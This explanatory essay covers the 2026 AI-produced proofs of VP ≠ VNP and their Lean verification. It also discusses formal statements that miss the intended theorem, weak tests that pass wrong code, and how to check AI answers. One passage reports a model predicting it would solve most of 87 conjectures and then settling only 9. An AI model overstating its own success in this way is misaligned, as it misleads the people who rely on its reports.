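On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other, both with Lean versions. Leslie Valiant had posed the conjecture in 1979. It concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square table of numbers. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, then

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a larger table, each product takes one number from every row and every column. A table with 20 rows has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, of these products. The determinant adds some and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for computing the determinant without calculating each product. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas for which the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size n. VNP is a class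 that includes the permanent. The two proofs establish that the permanent is not in VP, so it has no shortcut of this kind.

Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent requires at least about

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

operations, where c is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Using base-2 logarithms, nᵈ is the same as 2^(d·log n). The ratio of the first exponent to the second is (c/d)·(log n)^(1/3), which grows without limit as n grows, however large d is. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is weaker but still sufficient.

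An internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and the Lean code, about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). Aaronson points out that the Lean versions certify the two results well beyond what journals normally require.

The theorem does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that programs limited to addition and multiplication could be much weaker than ordinary computers, so a task that is hard for such programs might be easy for an ordinary computer.

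### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A checked proof settles the formal statement, and people still have to judge whether that statement matches the one they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

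In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that turned a hard conjecture into an easy true statement would be more dangerous, because a model could then prove it.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different result from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found about 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems. The difference matters because errors get through without Lean. Three papers that had no Lean code were retracted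 because of a sign error.

Checking a statement can take a lot of work. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized, the definitions alone take around 5,600 lines. The statement VP ≠ VNP is easier to check. Lowengrub's *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (2026) defines the circuits in a short paragraph, and defining the permanent takes one line.

A reader who trusts a formally verified statement may not understand why it is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Friedman holds that mathematicians know a result only once they have studied the proof and convinced themselves.

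### Programs that pass their tests

Programmers usually check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the output with the expected result. This takes little effort, but it covers only the cases they tried. Suppose a bank wants a program that approves a loan when the repayment is at most a third of income. A tester tries an income of 3,000 with a repayment of 900, which the program should approve, and with a repayment of 1,200, which it should refuse. A program that ignores income and approves every repayment up to 1,000 passes both tests. But it would also approve a repayment of 900 for someone who earns 1,000.

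Repeated attempts make weak tests a bigger problem, because a system that keeps the first program to pass will keep a wrong program that passes as readily as a correct one. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues added many more tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and found that a good deal of the GPT-4 and ChatGPT code that had passed the original tests was wrong. Both models are old, but weak tests can pass wrong code from any model.

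More tests help with ordinary use, but they help less against attackers, who look for inputs that nobody tested. A proof, however, can cover every input. The programmer writes a specification, such as "for every income and repayment, the program approves exactly when three times the repayment is at most the income", and a checker confirms that the code meets it. The bank still has to check that the specification states the rule it wants.

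The essay *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* compares such proofs to a tax return, which shows how the amount owed was calculated. An auditor can check the return without searching the whole tax code for a better one. The essay also warns that retrying until a proof passes may take a very long time, or forever. Someone working on an open conjecture can wait, but software flying an aircraft through bad weather needs an answer at once, and doing nothing may cause a crash.

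### Advice, diagnosis and forecasts

Many questions people ask chatbots have answers that are hard to check. We eventually learn whether a forecast was right, but too late to choose between 20 attempts at it. Confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy or months of observation. Two sensible people may never agree on whether career advice was good.

One partial remedy is to compare repeated answers and abstain unless they agree. If a model gets a two-option question right 70 percent of the time, five independent answers all agree in only 17 percent of cases, but when they do, they are right almost 99 percent of the time. If it gets the question right 40 percent of the time, the five agree in 9 percent of cases and are right in only 12 percent of those. Agreement is therefore reassuring only if the model is usually right about that kind of question, and the user often doesn't know whether it is.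 The medical ensembles also sometimes agreed on a wrong diagnosis.

Repeating a question with an irrelevant detail changed, such as the postcode on a loan application, can catch errors that asking the identical question again misses, but only if the tester thinks to change the right detail.

Expert review covers more, but it is slow. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI-written proof, with no Lean version, for a problem the researcher had failed to solve years earlier. The researcher suspected the proof was correct but expected that proving the result from scratch would be easier than working through it. If checking an answer takes an expert as much work as producing one, generating 20 answers does not help.

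Developers can sometimes reduce the part of a task that needs judgment. A language model could extract only the income and the repayment from a loan application, and an ordinary program could then apply the bank's rule. The loan officer could check the two numbers against the applicant's documents, and the postcode could affect the decision only if it made the model misread one of them. This works only when somebody can write the rule down, so it doesn't work for loans that the bank leaves to the officer's judgment, or for most personal advice.

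### Reasoning, or search and selection?

The proofs are strong evidence that models can reason, because a checker can reject bad ideas but cannot produce good ones. Generating whole drafts and discarding the failures could hardly have produced 73,000 lines of Lean. If each line had a 99.9 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a complete draft would be right about twice in 10³² attempts. Checking each step avoids this problem, but the model still has to find intermediate results that lead to the goal.

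Experts also see new ideas in these proofs. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge said the proofs went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, as Zhang reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). Lowengrub, who had thought about the problem in graduate school, found "some beautiful ideas" in them. The argument reduces the problem to a simple theorem about graphs, whose proof connects algebra with Euclidean geometry in a new way. It would be hard to call this retrieval without also applying the word to much of what mathematicians do.

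Sceptics can reply that the public sees the results of a search only after the failures have been removed. OpenAI's 722 papers settled 372 major open problems, but its system solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). That figure partly addresses Marcus's complaint that outsiders could not tell how often the system failed, but it counts problems rather than attempts. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled only 9 of 87 conjectures, though it had predicted that it would solve most of them. On this view, the models are good at proposing promising steps in a field where software can reject the bad ones, and their success there is little evidence that their answers are reliable when nobody checks them.

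The reply is right about unchecked answers, but it doesn't show that the models fail to reason. Mathematicians also try many approaches, discard most of them and publish the one that worked. Selecting among attempts only works if the model has a reasonable chance of producing a good idea. A model can sometimes produce a valid new argument without applying a method reliably. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that counts as reasoning or whether, as Linzen would require, the model must be reliable.

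Fortnow's expectations show how hard it is to infer one ability from another. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic and was a long way from filling in the details of an informal proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admitted failing to imagine that AI would soon find the proofs themselves. Fortnow still believes that the P versus NP problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

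The companies could narrow the dispute by publishing how many attempts each proof took, how often the first version of each step was valid, and how much the checker rejected. Selection would explain little of the success if most steps were right the first time, but much more if the models discarded thousands of failed steps for each one they kept.
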